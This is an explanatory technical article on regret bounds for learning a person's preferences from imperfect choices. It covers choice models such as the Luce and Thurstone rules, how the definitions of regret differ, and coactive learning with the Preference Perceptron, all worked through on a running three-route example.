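# Regret guarantees for learning a person's preferences from imperfect choices

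## What does a regret guarantee promise about learning someone's preferences?

Preference learning is the task of working out what a person values from the choices they make. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, give the example of a map service that must suggest one of many routes. Drivers differ in how they weigh travel time, traffic, turns and distance, but the service sees only the route a driver takes, not those weights. The same problem arises in search engines, recommender systems and online product configurators. In all of these cases, choices are imperfect evidence because people overlook options, misjudge them, or stop looking once they find something good enough.

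An algorithm that learns this way makes poor suggestions at first. Regret measures how much utility the person loses as a result. It is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of what the algorithm offered, added up over all rounds. A regret guarantee is a theorem that gives an upper bound on this sum, under stated assumptions about how the person chooses. It does not guarantee that the algorithm learns the person's preferences accurately, because an algorithm can make good offers even when its model of those preferences is far off.

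"Regret" has two other meanings in related research that don't apply to the bounds discussed here. It can mean an emotion. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* describes the sense of loss people may feel when they discover that another alternative would have served them better. In preference elicitation, "minimax regret" is a worst-case criterion for choosing recommendations or questions.

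### One round of learning

Learning proceeds in rounds, numbered from $t=1$ to $T$.

1. A context $x_t$ arrives, such as a search query or a start and a destination, and settles which options are available.
2. The learner uses its current estimate of the person's preferences to offer one option or several. The options on offer form the query, or choice set.
3. The person chooses.
4. The learner sees the choice and updates its estimate.

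Models differ mainly in the middle two steps. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2017) presents the Choice Perceptron, an algorithm designed for things like custom computers and travel plans. The learner offers a set of items and the person picks one. The update then shifts the estimated weights towards the features of the chosen item and away from the average features of the rejected ones. In *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), the learner presents a single object, such as a ranking of web pages, and the person responds with a somewhat better one, for example by clicking on results further down. In the model of Gollapudi and colleagues, the learner recommends one action and then observes the action that is best for the person.

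In all of these models the learner sees which option the person took, and never a number for how much they liked it. The guarantees are nonetheless about such numbers, so the theory needs a utility function: a function that scores each option by how much the person values it. The usual assumption is that it is linear,

$$u(x,y)=\langle w^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w^*_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists $d$ features of option $y$ in context $x$, and $w^*$ lists the weights the person puts on them. The learner can compute the features but can't observe the weights. The assumption is less restrictive than it may look, because a feature can combine several raw attributes ("fast and scenic"), though someone has to include that feature in the list.

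A small example will serve throughout. There are two features, and the person's weights are $w^*=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Three options are available:

- A has features $(1,0)$ and utility $0.6$.
- B has features $(0,1)$ and utility $0.8$.
- C has features $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and utility $0.36+0.64=1$.

C is the best option, so offering A costs the person $0.4$ and offering B costs $0.2$. These are instantaneous regrets. Writing $y_t^*$ for the best available option in round $t$ and $y_t$ for the learner's offer, the three quantities in use are

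$$r_t=u(x_t,y_t^*)-u(x_t,y_t),\qquad R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t,\qquad \frac{R_T}{T},$$

the instantaneous, cumulative and average regret.

### What √T, log T and constant growth mean for the person

A learner that offers A in every round has cumulative regret $0.4\,T$, and its average regret stays at $0.4$ forever. Any bound that grows more slowly than $T$ rules this out, since dividing by $T$ then sends the average to zero. How fast it gets there makes a large practical difference. Suppose offering A is the only mistake the learner makes. Leaving out the multipliers that real bounds carry, this is how many times it can offer A before it breaks each ceiling:

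| Rounds $T$ | Ceiling $\sqrt{T}$ | Ceiling $\ln T$ | Ceiling 4, whatever $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 23 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 34 | 10 |

Under a $\sqrt{T}$ bound, the bad offers never have to stop, but they must become rarer. The bound allows them in a quarter of the first hundred rounds, but in only a quarter of one percent of the first million. Halving the ceiling on average regret takes four times as many rounds. Under a logarithmic bound, doubling the number of rounds adds only $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the ceiling on total regret, less than the regret from two more offers of A. A constant bound is stronger still. With these three options, the smallest mistake adds $0.2$ to the regret, so a ceiling of 4 allows at most twenty mistakes ever, although it doesn't limit when the last one happens. If the options change from round to round, near-ties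 can occur, and a learner may keep making mistakes that each add very little regret.

The multipliers can reverse this ordering for any realistic $T$. Gollapudi and colleagues prove two bounds for the same problem, one of order $d\log T$ and one of order $\exp(d\log d)$, which does not depend on $T$. With ten features, and again ignoring the unspecified constants, the second bound is $10^{10}$, and the first stays below that until $\ln T$ reaches a billion. Many guarantees, including the one for the Choice Perceptron, bound *expected* regret, which is an average over the randomness in the person's choices, so regret in an unlucky run can be higher.

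### Which option the learner pays for

When the learner offers several options at once, "the utility of what the learner offered" is ambiguous. Dragone and colleagues calculate regret from the best option in the set, as do Gollapudi and colleagues in the version of their problem where the learner recommends a list. Offering A together with C then adds no regret, even if the person picks A.

The main alternatives have names in the literature on dueling bandits, in which an algorithm learns from comparisons between two options. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, define *weak regret* by the better of the two options and *average regret* by the mean of the two. This average is over the pair and does not involve dividing by $T$. For the pair A and C, the weak regret is $0$ and the average regret is $(2\cdot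 1-0.6-1)/2=0.2$. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, leave out the division by two, which would give $0.4$. An older definition, which *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) presents alongside its own, uses probabilities of winning a comparison in place of utilities. If the person prefers C to A 60 percent of the time, this definition gives $(0.6+0.5-1)/2=0.05$. The same offer therefore has four different regret values, and only the difference between $0.2$ and $0.4$ is harmless, because it is just a factor of two.

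Which measure of regret is right depends on what happens to the options after the learner offers them. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, give the example of food delivery apps, where a poor restaurant in the list does little harm as long as the customer's favourite is there too. They contrast this with a search engine that tests two ranking algorithms by interleaving their results on one page, where the worse algorithm makes part of the page worse. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) adds the example of clinical trials, where the inferior treatment can have serious side effects.

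The better of two options is at least as good as their mean, so weak regret never exceeds average regret, and any upper bound on average regret also bounds weak regret. The converse does not hold, since a learner that always offers A and C has zero weak regret but average regret $0.2\,T$.

Chen and Frazier show that the gap affects what an algorithm can achieve. They take a fixed list of $N$ options, one of which the person prefers to each of the others more than half the time, and measure regret by counting rounds. Weak regret counts a round unless the best option is in the pair, while what they call strong regret counts it unless the best option fills both places. Their algorithm, Winner Stays, keeps expected weak regret below a constant, whereas strong regret must grow like $N\log T$ in the worst case. In the example, offering C against C teaches the learner nothing, so every further check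 on C adds strong regret. The learner can keep testing C against challengers without adding weak regret. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) has since obtained a weak-regret bound that is constant in $T$ and grows only linearly in $N$.

Weak regret loses this advantage in the setting of Bengs and colleagues, where features and contexts vary. They prove that it must grow at least like $\sqrt{dT}$ in the worst case, the same order as average regret. The results differ partly because Chen and Frazier fix $p$, the lowest probability with which the person picks the better option of any pair, while a worst-case bound over all instances must cover people with arbitrarily slight preferences. Chen and Frazier's constant depends on $p$, and for three options in a consistent order their formula gives about 40 rounds when $p=0.9$ and about 42,600 when $p=0.6$.

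Whether learning can succeed at all sometimes depends on how regret is defined. Suppose a person tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No linear utility function produces such a cycle, but *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) allows for it. Any single option the learner offers loses to another, so regret measured on the options actually offered must in general grow in proportion to $T$. But a suitable random mixture of the three doesn't lose to any option on average, so regret measured on the mixture can be zero.

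### When the person's own choice is the benchmark

The remaining version needs a person who sometimes chooses badly. The standard account of why people do so goes back to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), in which Simon proposed replacing the all-knowing maximiser of economic theory with a chooser who has limited information and limited power to compute. Such a chooser may consider only some of the available options, or may take the first satisfactory one, as when someone selling a house accepts any offer above 15,000 dollars. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about $10^{24}$ variations, and that a selective search for clearly won positions cut these to fewer than a hundred. Choosing under such limits is called bounded rationality. A boundedly rational person in the example might overlook C and take B.

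Now let the person choose for themselves from everything available, while the learner tries to recommend something as good. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, measure regret against what the person actually chose. If the person took B and the learner recommended B, this regret is zero, although the person could have had C. If the learner recommended C, it is $-0.2$. A low value means that following the recommendations would have served the person about as well as their own choices did. Writing $\bar y_t$ for the person's choice, the link to regret against the best option is an identity:

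$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(x_t,y_t^*)-u(x_t,y_t)\big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(x_t,\bar y_t)-u(x_t,y_t)\big]+D_T.$$

The last term, $D_T=\sum_t[u(x_t,y_t^*)-u(x_t,\bar y_t)]$, is the cumulative shortfall, the total utility the person loses through their own suboptimal choices. It must be added to a bound on regret against the person's own choices to get a bound on regret against the best option. If the person loses $0.1$ per round, then $D_T=0.1\,T$, and even a constant bound on regret against their choices allows an average loss of about $0.1$ per round against the best option, however large $T$ gets. If the person errs in only a few rounds, the two regrets are nearly the same. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, observe that when each round's loss is bounded, the two regrets differ by at most a constant multiple of the number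 of rounds with a suboptimal choice.

### Low regret without accurate weights

Suppose the learner's estimate in the example is $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The person cares more about the second feature than the first, so the estimate is wrong. But it scores A and B at $0.5$ and C at $0.7$, so the learner offers C and incurs zero regret. An estimate $(a,b)$ with positive weights ranks C first whenever $b$ lies between $a/2$ and $3a$. This range covers an arc of 45 degrees, half of all the directions with two positive weights, so the learner doesn't need a lucky guess to choose C. If the same three options come up every day and the person always picks C, the learner can't narrow down its estimate within that range, but it still incurs no regret.

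Accuracy does guarantee low regret. The learner offers the option that its estimate $\hat w$ scores highest, so $\hat w$ scores the truly best option no higher than the offer, and

$$\langle w^*,\phi(y^*)-\phi(y)\rangle\le\langle w^*-\hat w,\phi(y^*)-\phi(y)\rangle\le\|w^*-\hat w\|\,\|\phi(y^*)-\phi(y)\|.$$

For the estimate $(0.5,\,0.5)$ this allows a loss of up to about $0.28$, although the actual loss is zero. Oki and Sakaue argue that regret is the appropriate measure because the person's choices carry no information about parts of $w^*$ that never affect which option is best, so no method can recover them. They note that one optimal choice reveals the direction of $w^*$ if the options fill a smoothly curved region such as an ellipsoid. But many directions lead to the same choice when the menu is a handful of separate options or a region with flat sides and corners.

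This ignorance can cause losses later. If the menu no longer includes C, the estimate $(0.5,\,0.5)$ ties A with B, though the person prefers B by $0.2$. Theorems that hold for arbitrary sequences of menus, such as those of Gollapudi and colleagues, still limit the total loss once such menus start to appear, but low regret on past menus does not.

Even unlimited menus cannot reveal the zero point or the scale of a person's utility. Adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves the person's choices unchanged. It also leaves regret unchanged, because regret is a difference in utility, so regret can be zero even on a menu where every option is bad. Similarly, a person with weights $(6,\,8)$ who always takes the best option makes the same choices as one with weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$, but offering A gives a regret of $4$ instead of $0.4$. *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models* states both facts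 for people who choose with some randomness. Their choice probabilities stay the same when a constant is added to every utility, or when every utility, including its random part, is multiplied by the same positive number. Yao and colleagues therefore set the length of the weight vector to 1, as the example does. Since this convention fixes the units of regret, comparing a regret of $0.4$ between two people means little. Determining the scale requires an assumption about the person's errors. If the learner knows in advance how noisy the choices are, then how often the person picks A over C shows how large the difference in utility between them is relative to that noise.

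## What can be assumed about a person who chooses imperfectly?

Suppose a learner sees the person in the example choose B. If the person never errs, B must be at least as good as every other option, and the learner can discard any weights that rank another option above it. If the person sometimes errs, a single choice of B is only weak evidence that it is the best option. Every regret bound therefore assumes a choice rule, which gives the probability of each choice given the utilities.

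### From perfect choice to a merely reasonable user

The most demanding rule is perfect choice, meaning that the person always takes the option with the highest utility. People aren't that consistent even on simple tasks. In an example from *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), a person ranks seven shades of red by brightness, and their answers will vary slightly between occasions.

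Luce's rule of 1959 puts such variation into a formula. From a choice set $Q$, the person picks option $y$ with probability

$$P(y\mid Q)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,u(y))}{\sum_{y'\in Q}\exp(\lambda\,u(y'))}.$$

With two options this becomes $1/(1+e^{-\lambda(u(y)-u(y'))})$, the Bradley-Terry model. AI researchers usually call the general rule Boltzmann rationality. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, raising the rationality parameter λ from zero to infinity takes the rule from random choice to perfect choice. At $\lambda=10$, an advantage of $0.1$ in utility multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by $e$, about 2.7. The effect of a given λ depends on the units of utility, which the example fixes by giving the weight vector length 1.

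Thurstone's older model starts from perception. The person perceives each utility with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and takes whichever option looks better, so that

$$P(y\succ y')=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u(y)-u(y')}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use this formula for a person who struggles to tell apart two options of similar utility. The Luce rule also has a noise interpretation, with a Gumbel distribution in place of the normal.

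Both models are special cases of $P(y\succ y')=F(u(y)-u(y'))$, where the link function $F$ increases with the difference in utility and satisfies $F(-z)=1-F(z)$. A bound for a general link function holds for any such $F$, usually subject to some limits on its slope.

Dragone and colleagues assume less. Their "reasonable" user picks each option in the set with a probability that is a non-decreasing function of its utility:

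$$u(y)\ge u(y')\;\Longrightarrow\;P(y\mid Q)\ge P(y'\mid Q).$$

They write this condition with an "if and only if", which is slightly too strong. A perfect chooser who prefers C to B and B to A will, when offered all three, choose A and B with the same probability, zero, even though B is better than A. The one-way version above admits perfect choosers, but it also admits people who choose at random, and nobody can learn anything from their choices. A regret bound therefore needs a further condition on how informative the choices are, such as α-informative feedback.

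Here are the rules applied to the example, with $\sigma$ set so that the normal model matches the Luce rule on B against A:

| Choice rule | B over A | C over A | C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Luce, $\lambda=1$ | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Luce, $\lambda=10$ | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Normal noise, $\sigma=0.12$ | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Reasonable user | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 | at least 0.33 |

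The Luce and normal models are hard to tell apart on these options, but their predictions differ when the gap between options is large. For two options $0.8$ apart, a person chooses the worse one about once in 3,000 choices under the Luce rule and about once in 800,000 under the normal model. A single absurd answer therefore sways a learner that assumes normal noise much more than one that assumes the Luce rule.

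The Luce rule for sets implies the Luce rule for pairs, which implies a link function, which implies a reasonable user on pairs. The normal model also implies a link function, but neither it nor the Luce rule implies the other. Perfect choice is the limit of both as the noise vanishes, and it also implies a reasonable user. None of these implications can be reversed. For example, a person might choose B over A 70 percent of the time, C over B 55 percent and C over A 60 percent. This person is reasonable on pairs because they choose the better option more than half the time in every pair. But C is better than B by $0.2$, the same amount by which B is better than A, and a link function would give both comparisons the same probability.

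### Two arguments for the Luce rule

Luce derived his rule from an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which *Choosing to Rank* (2018) states in two parts. First, given that the person's choice from a large set fell within a subset, the probability that it was option $y$ must equal the probability of choosing $y$ from the subset alone. Second, if the person never chooses an option from a small set, they must never choose it from any larger set that includes the smaller one. In the example at $\lambda=10$, the odds of C over B are $e^2\approx7.4$ whether or not A is available.

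The Luce rule is easy to derive when every option has some chance of being chosen. Let $v(y)$ be the odds of choosing $y$ over a fixed reference option. These odds are the same in every set, so the choice probabilities in any set are proportional to $v$. Writing $v(y)=\exp(\lambda u(y))$ gives the rule.

The axiom guarantees some positive numbers $v$, but it does not determine how they relate to a utility function that is linear in the features. Setting $v=u$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, which also satisfy the axiom. A person who systematically favours the worst option can also satisfy it. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) proves that the axiom holds exactly when the options with a nonzero chance are the best ones under some preference and a conditioning rule links the probabilities across sets. If every option has a nonzero chance, that preference can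 be indifference among all of them. The axiom requires consistency across sets of options, so the claim that choices follow utility needs a separate assumption.

A second derivation does supply a reason to follow utility. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, treat thinking as costly. The person begins with habitual choice probabilities $P_0$ and moves to new ones, $P$, chosen to maximise

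$$\sum_y P(y)\,u(y)-\frac1\lambda\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the person has moved away from habit, and $1/\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of movement. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives $P(y)\propto P_0(y)\exp(\lambda u(y))$. If $P_0$ is uniform, it cancels and leaves the Luce rule.

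To test this, Ortega and Stocker gave 30 online participants visual puzzles with eight possible answers, one of them correct. Each participant did 90 training puzzles of ten seconds each, then 285 test puzzles lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long they would have. The fitted λ rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time available. Under time pressure, people fell back on habitual answers, such as the one that was most often correct. The predictions of the model with habits differed from the observed choice frequencies by 0.035 bits on average, compared with 0.050 bits for the plain Luce rule.

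This supports the idea that λ reflects the resources available for a decision, but it counts against the version of the rule that most learning algorithms assume. The evidence is limited because Ortega and Stocker measured both errors on the data they had fitted, and the habit term makes the model more flexible. The puzzles also had right answers, which choices of a route or a holiday usually don't.

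If habits do matter, even the weakest assumption can fail. Suppose the person in the example habitually takes A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each. At $\lambda=1$, the formula predicts that they pick A about 75 percent of the time and C, the best option, about 14 percent, so they are not a reasonable user. Yet their choices satisfy Luce's axiom, so the learner cannot detect the problem from the choices alone. A learner that assumes the plain Luce rule with $\lambda=1$ will estimate that A is worth about $1.7$ more than C, when C is really worth $0.4$ more than A.

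*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the Luce rule differently, as the most random behaviour compatible with a given average loss. This lets us interpret λ in terms of average loss. In the example, $\lambda=10$ corresponds to a loss of $0.03$ per choice and $\lambda=1$ to $0.17$, compared with $0.20$ for choosing at random. The paper describes such a chooser as satisficing and treats the two ideas as equivalent, but Simon's house seller, who takes the first offer above a threshold, is sensitive to the order of the offers in a way the Luce rule is not. The λ that corresponds to a given average loss also depends on the menu. A loss of $0.03$ per choice implies $\lambda=10$ on the full menu, but about $8.7$ on a menu of just A and B.

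### Duplicates, decoys and persistent errors

*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) cites a 1960 example of Debreu's as a case where Luce's axiom does not apply. His objection concerns near-identical options. At $\lambda=1$, the person picks C over B 55 percent of the time. If the map service lists route B twice, under two names, the Luce rule treats the copy as a full competitor, and C's share falls to 38 percent. A real driver would presumably see two routes and still take C about 55 percent of the time.

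The same objection applies to the weaker assumption. Suppose the menu is A and two copies of B, and the driver again treats the copies as one route. The driver still picks A 45 percent of the time, but picks each copy of B only 27.5 percent of the time. Since each copy has higher utility than A but is chosen less often, the driver is not a reasonable user on this set. A learner can avoid the problem by asking about pairs or by removing near-duplicates from its queries.

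Decoy effects violate the axiom in the opposite direction. A decoy is an option clearly worse than one of the others, such as a route with features $(0,\,0.9)$, which matches B on the first feature but is worse on the second. Under the Luce rule, adding an option lowers the probability of choosing each of the others. The same is true of any model in which the person adds noise to each utility and takes the highest, as long as the menu doesn't affect the noise. But psychologists have found that a decoy can make people more likely to choose the option it resembles, apparently because that option is easy to see as better than the decoy. Dragone and colleagues' condition for being reasonable only compares options within one menu, so someone influenced by decoys can still satisfy it. They would violate it if a decoy placed next to A made them choose A more often than B.

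Other failures appear only when one person chooses repeatedly. Under the Luce rule, errors in different rounds are independent once the utilities are fixed. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes a longer route four days in a row. A model that assumes Boltzmann choice, and is given that the commuter wants the shortest route, still predicts the shortest route on day five with high confidence because it cannot represent a habit.

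Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In some of the kitchens, it predicted human actions no better than a random baseline. Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies, so that a person who errs once in a situation will probably err the same way there again. This version predicted human actions far better, about as well as a model trained by imitation on much more human data. The goal of the game was known in these tests, but a preference learner has to infer the goal, and would tend to interpret the commuter's habit as a liking for the longer route.

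### Judging a path by its decisions

In many applications, people compare short stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot moving. Researchers usually assume that people add up the reward in each clip and apply the Luce rule to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look at the quality of the decisions instead. In their example, one car is speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second has lost any reward so far, but most people would prefer it.

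Their model scores a path $\sigma$ by how much it gives up relative to the best possible behaviour from the same start. When actions have certain effects, this loss is

$$\ell(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[\text{reward}(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward anyone could still collect from state $s$. The person prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_2)-\ell(\sigma_1))})$. In a task that costs 1 per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps directly away from it both collect a reward of $-2$, but their losses are 0 and 4. When outcomes depend on luck, the model scores the decision and ignores the luck, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad choice even if it wins. Knox and colleagues call $\ell$ the path's regret, though it has nothing to do with what a learner offers.

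People on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned a delivery task on a 10-by-10 grid and then compared pairs of short paths. Excluding participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out answers, the decision-quality model had a log loss of 0.57 and the reward-total model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically gave the actual answer a probability of roughly 57 and 54 percent respectively, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The decision-quality model did better, but both predicted individual answers poorly.

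The experiment tests what goes into the utility function, not the shape of the logistic link, which both models keep. The two models are equivalent for complete routes with the same start and destination and no randomness, so the driver example is unaffected. The difference matters when the options are fragments whose consequences fall outside the fragment itself.

### When the person cannot compare

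All the rules so far require an answer. Benavoli and colleagues consider people who would rather say they can't compare two options, and distinguish two reasons for doing so.

The person may not perceive small differences in utility, and so choose only when the utilities differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of $0.3$ in the example, they can't tell A from B or B from C, but they prefer C to A.

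Alternatively, the person may have several utility functions and no settled way to trade them off. If the driver values the two features separately, then A, B and C are all incomparable, because in every pair, each option is better on one feature and worse on the other. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that, when forced to choose, the person uses a weighted sum of the two utilities, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. They show that a fully rational person then appears to choose noisily, with choice probabilities close to the normal model's. The apparent noise differs between pairs and is greatest when one option is much better on one utility and much worse on the other.

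In the example, suppose the driver's weights average $3/7$ and $4/7$, the same proportions as $0.6$ and $0.8$, with a standard deviation of $0.1$. The driver then prefers B to A about 76 percent of the time and C to B about 96 percent. A and B are opposite extremes, so small changes in the weights often reverse their order. Because the two gaps in utility are equal, no single link function can produce both percentages, even though the driver's choices between pairs are reasonable.

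Benavoli and colleagues conclude that learners should let people decline to answer. Knox and colleagues offered a "can't tell" button but left those answers out of their analysis. Regret bounds raise a further problem because regret is defined relative to one utility function. If a person has two and no fixed way to combine them, there may be no best option to measure regret against.

### Can a wrong but simple model be good enough?

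People usually defend the Luce rule by saying that it can be useful even if it isn't true. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists cases where the rule has successfully explained how people bet and what they look at in adverts. Low regret also doesn't require accurate weights.

Knox and colleagues provide some support for this. In their delivery task, both models always produced near-optimal behaviour when learning from about 180 or more human preferences. With fewer than a hundred, the decision-quality model succeeded more often. But the simple reward-total model depended on a second batch of comparisons, which they had collected purely to help it. Without that batch, it led to behaviour worse than acting at random.

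Simulations give a mixed answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that assumed $\lambda=1$ with one that estimated λ from the data. Estimating λ helped, but the Luce rule doesn't fit some systematic biases at any λ. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that always assuming Boltzmann choice harmed learning far more than the irrationalities themselves did when the learner knew what they were. In one case, a simulated person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further off, and a learner that assumed Boltzmann choice inferred that the distant reward was worth little. Some irrationalities even helped a learner that knew about them, because a predictable mistake can reveal what a person wants.

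A wrong link function is fairly harmless for a single pair of options. Any reasonable person picks the better one at least half the time, so with enough answers a learner won't reverse their order, although it may misjudge the gap. The error matters more when the learner uses a linear utility function to extend those gaps to new options. If the learner fits the Luce rule to the driver's 76 and 96 percent, it estimates that the second feature matters 1.13 times as much as the first, when the true ratio is 1.33. It still ranks A, B and C correctly, but between A and a new route with features $(0,\,0.85)$, it will recommend A, which is worth $0.08$ less to the driver. More answers to the same two questions won't correct this.

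## How much regret remains if the person only improves on what they are shown?

The idea of α-informative feedback comes from coactive learning, in which the person answers a single offer with a somewhat better option. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced the model with examples such as a service that recommends a film to someone who then browses the collection and rents a different one. The customer may have missed better films, so the learner can't treat the rented film as the best, but it can learn that the customer preferred it to the recommendation.

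Someone improving on a suggestion can bring in options the learner never showed, unlike someone choosing from an offered set. Gollapudi and colleagues analyse a setting where the person's answer need only be as good as the best option on a short list. If the list has one option, the person can simply return it, and the learner learns nothing. If it has two, and the number of available options is exponential in the number of features $d$, there are cases where every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to $T$ until it reaches a level exponential in $d$. Coactive learning avoids this by assuming that the person's own search achieves a certain share of the possible improvement.

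### α-informative feedback

Let $y_t$ be the learner's offer, $\bar y_t$ the person's answer and $y_t^*$ the best available option. Feedback is *strictly α-informative* if, in every round,

$$u(x_t,\bar y_t)-u(x_t,y_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big[u(x_t,y_t^*)-u(x_t,y_t)\big],\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

The left side is the person's gain over the offer. The bracket is the most they could have gained, which is also the learner's instantaneous regret $r_t$. In the running example, a person who is offered A could gain $0.4$ by switching to C. If they return B instead, they gain $0.2$, which satisfies the condition for any α up to $0.5$.

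People will sometimes fall short of this, so the general definition adds a slack $\xi_t$ to each round:

$$u(x_t,\bar y_t)-u(x_t,y_t)=\alpha\,r_t-\xi_t.$$

If the learner offers C and the person mistakenly returns B, they lose $0.2$ when there was nothing to gain, so the slack is $0.2$ for every α. If the learner offers A and the person accepts it, the slack is $0.4\,\alpha$. The slack measures how far the person departs from the strict condition. Some value of it fits any behaviour, so the equation does not restrict what the person can do.

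The *expected* form replaces the gain with its average over the person's possible answers to that offer, and $\xi_t$ with an expected slack $\bar\xi_t$. Suppose a person closes half the gap with probability 0.9 and otherwise accepts the offer unchanged. No positive α satisfies the strict condition in every round, but the average gain is 45 percent of the gap, so the feedback is 0.45-informative in expectation with no slack. The 2012 paper requires slack to be non-negative. In their 2015 paper, Shivaswamy and Joachims also allow negative slack, so rounds in which the person gains more than a fraction α of the gap can offset rounds in which they gain less.

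### The Preference Perceptron and its regret bound

The basic algorithm, the Preference Perceptron, starts from $w_1=0$. In each round, it offers the option that its current estimate $w_t$ scores highest and adds the difference between the person's answer and the offer:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\Delta_t,\qquad \Delta_t=\phi(x_t,\bar y_t)-\phi(x_t,y_t).$$

Suppose A, B and C are available in every round. All three tie at first, and the learner offers A. The person returns B, and the estimate becomes $(-1,\,1)$. The learner now offers B, the person returns C, and the estimate becomes $(-0.4,\,0.8)$. This still ranks B first, so the learner offers B again, the person returns C again, and the estimate becomes $(0.2,\,0.6)$, which ties B with C. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of C, the person has nothing left to improve, and learning stops with a total regret of $0.8$.

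The regret bound follows from two facts about the estimate. Assume that no feature vector is longer than $b$.

The first fact is that the estimate grows slowly. Expanding the square gives

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2=\|w_t\|^2+2\langle w_t,\Delta_t\rangle+\|\Delta_t\|^2.$$

The learner offered the option with the highest score under $w_t$, so the person's answer can't score higher, and the middle term is at most zero. The last term is at most $4b^2$ because $\Delta_t$ is the difference of two vectors of length at most $b$. Therefore, $\|w_{T+1}\|\le 2b\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds.

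The second fact is that the estimate's alignment with the true weights grows with regret. Since $w_{T+1}$ is the sum of all the updates,

$$\langle w^*,w_{T+1}\rangle=\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u(x_t,\bar y_t)-u(x_t,y_t)\big]=\alpha R_T-\sum_{t=1}^T\xi_t.$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this inner product is at most $\|w^*\|\,\|w_{T+1}\|$, and so at most $2b\|w^*\|\sqrt T$. Rearranging and dividing by $\alpha T$ gives the bound:

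$$\frac{R_T}{T}\;\le\;\frac{2b\,\|w^*\|}{\alpha\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^T\xi_t.$$

In other words, high regret would mean many updates pointing towards $w^*$, and these would make the estimate longer than it can be.

With $b=\|w^*\|=1$ and no slack, the bound is $2/(\alpha\sqrt T)$. Guaranteeing an average regret of $0.1$ takes 1,600 rounds at $\alpha=0.5$ and 40,000 at $\alpha=0.1$, because the number of rounds grows with $1/\alpha^2$. The numbers of options and features don't appear in the bound.

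The slack term doesn't shrink with time unless the average slack does, and dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies it. At $\alpha=0.1$, an average slack that stays at $0.02$ adds $0.2$ to the bound, however long the learning continues. If the person always accepts the offer, then $\xi_t=\alpha r_t$ and the slack term equals the average regret, so the bound is still true but no longer limits the regret.

The algorithm doesn't need α as an input. The bound holds for every α at once, with slack that depends on α, so we can use the α that gives the lowest bound. The same proof works for the expected form if we take expectations throughout, and it then bounds expected regret. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) uses this version for a learner that proposes robot trajectories.

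In simulations, weak feedback increased regret less than the bound suggests. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data on web-search relevance and film ratings, and regret at $\alpha=0.1$ was much less than ten times the regret at $\alpha=1$. One reason is that the simulated people often improved the offer by more than $\alpha$ required. But the slack term did matter when simulated searchers followed relevance ratings that no linear utility function fits. Average regret then did not fall to zero, and it was slightly higher when they looked through 25 results instead of 10, because a longer search gave them more chances to pick a result with a mistakenly high rating.

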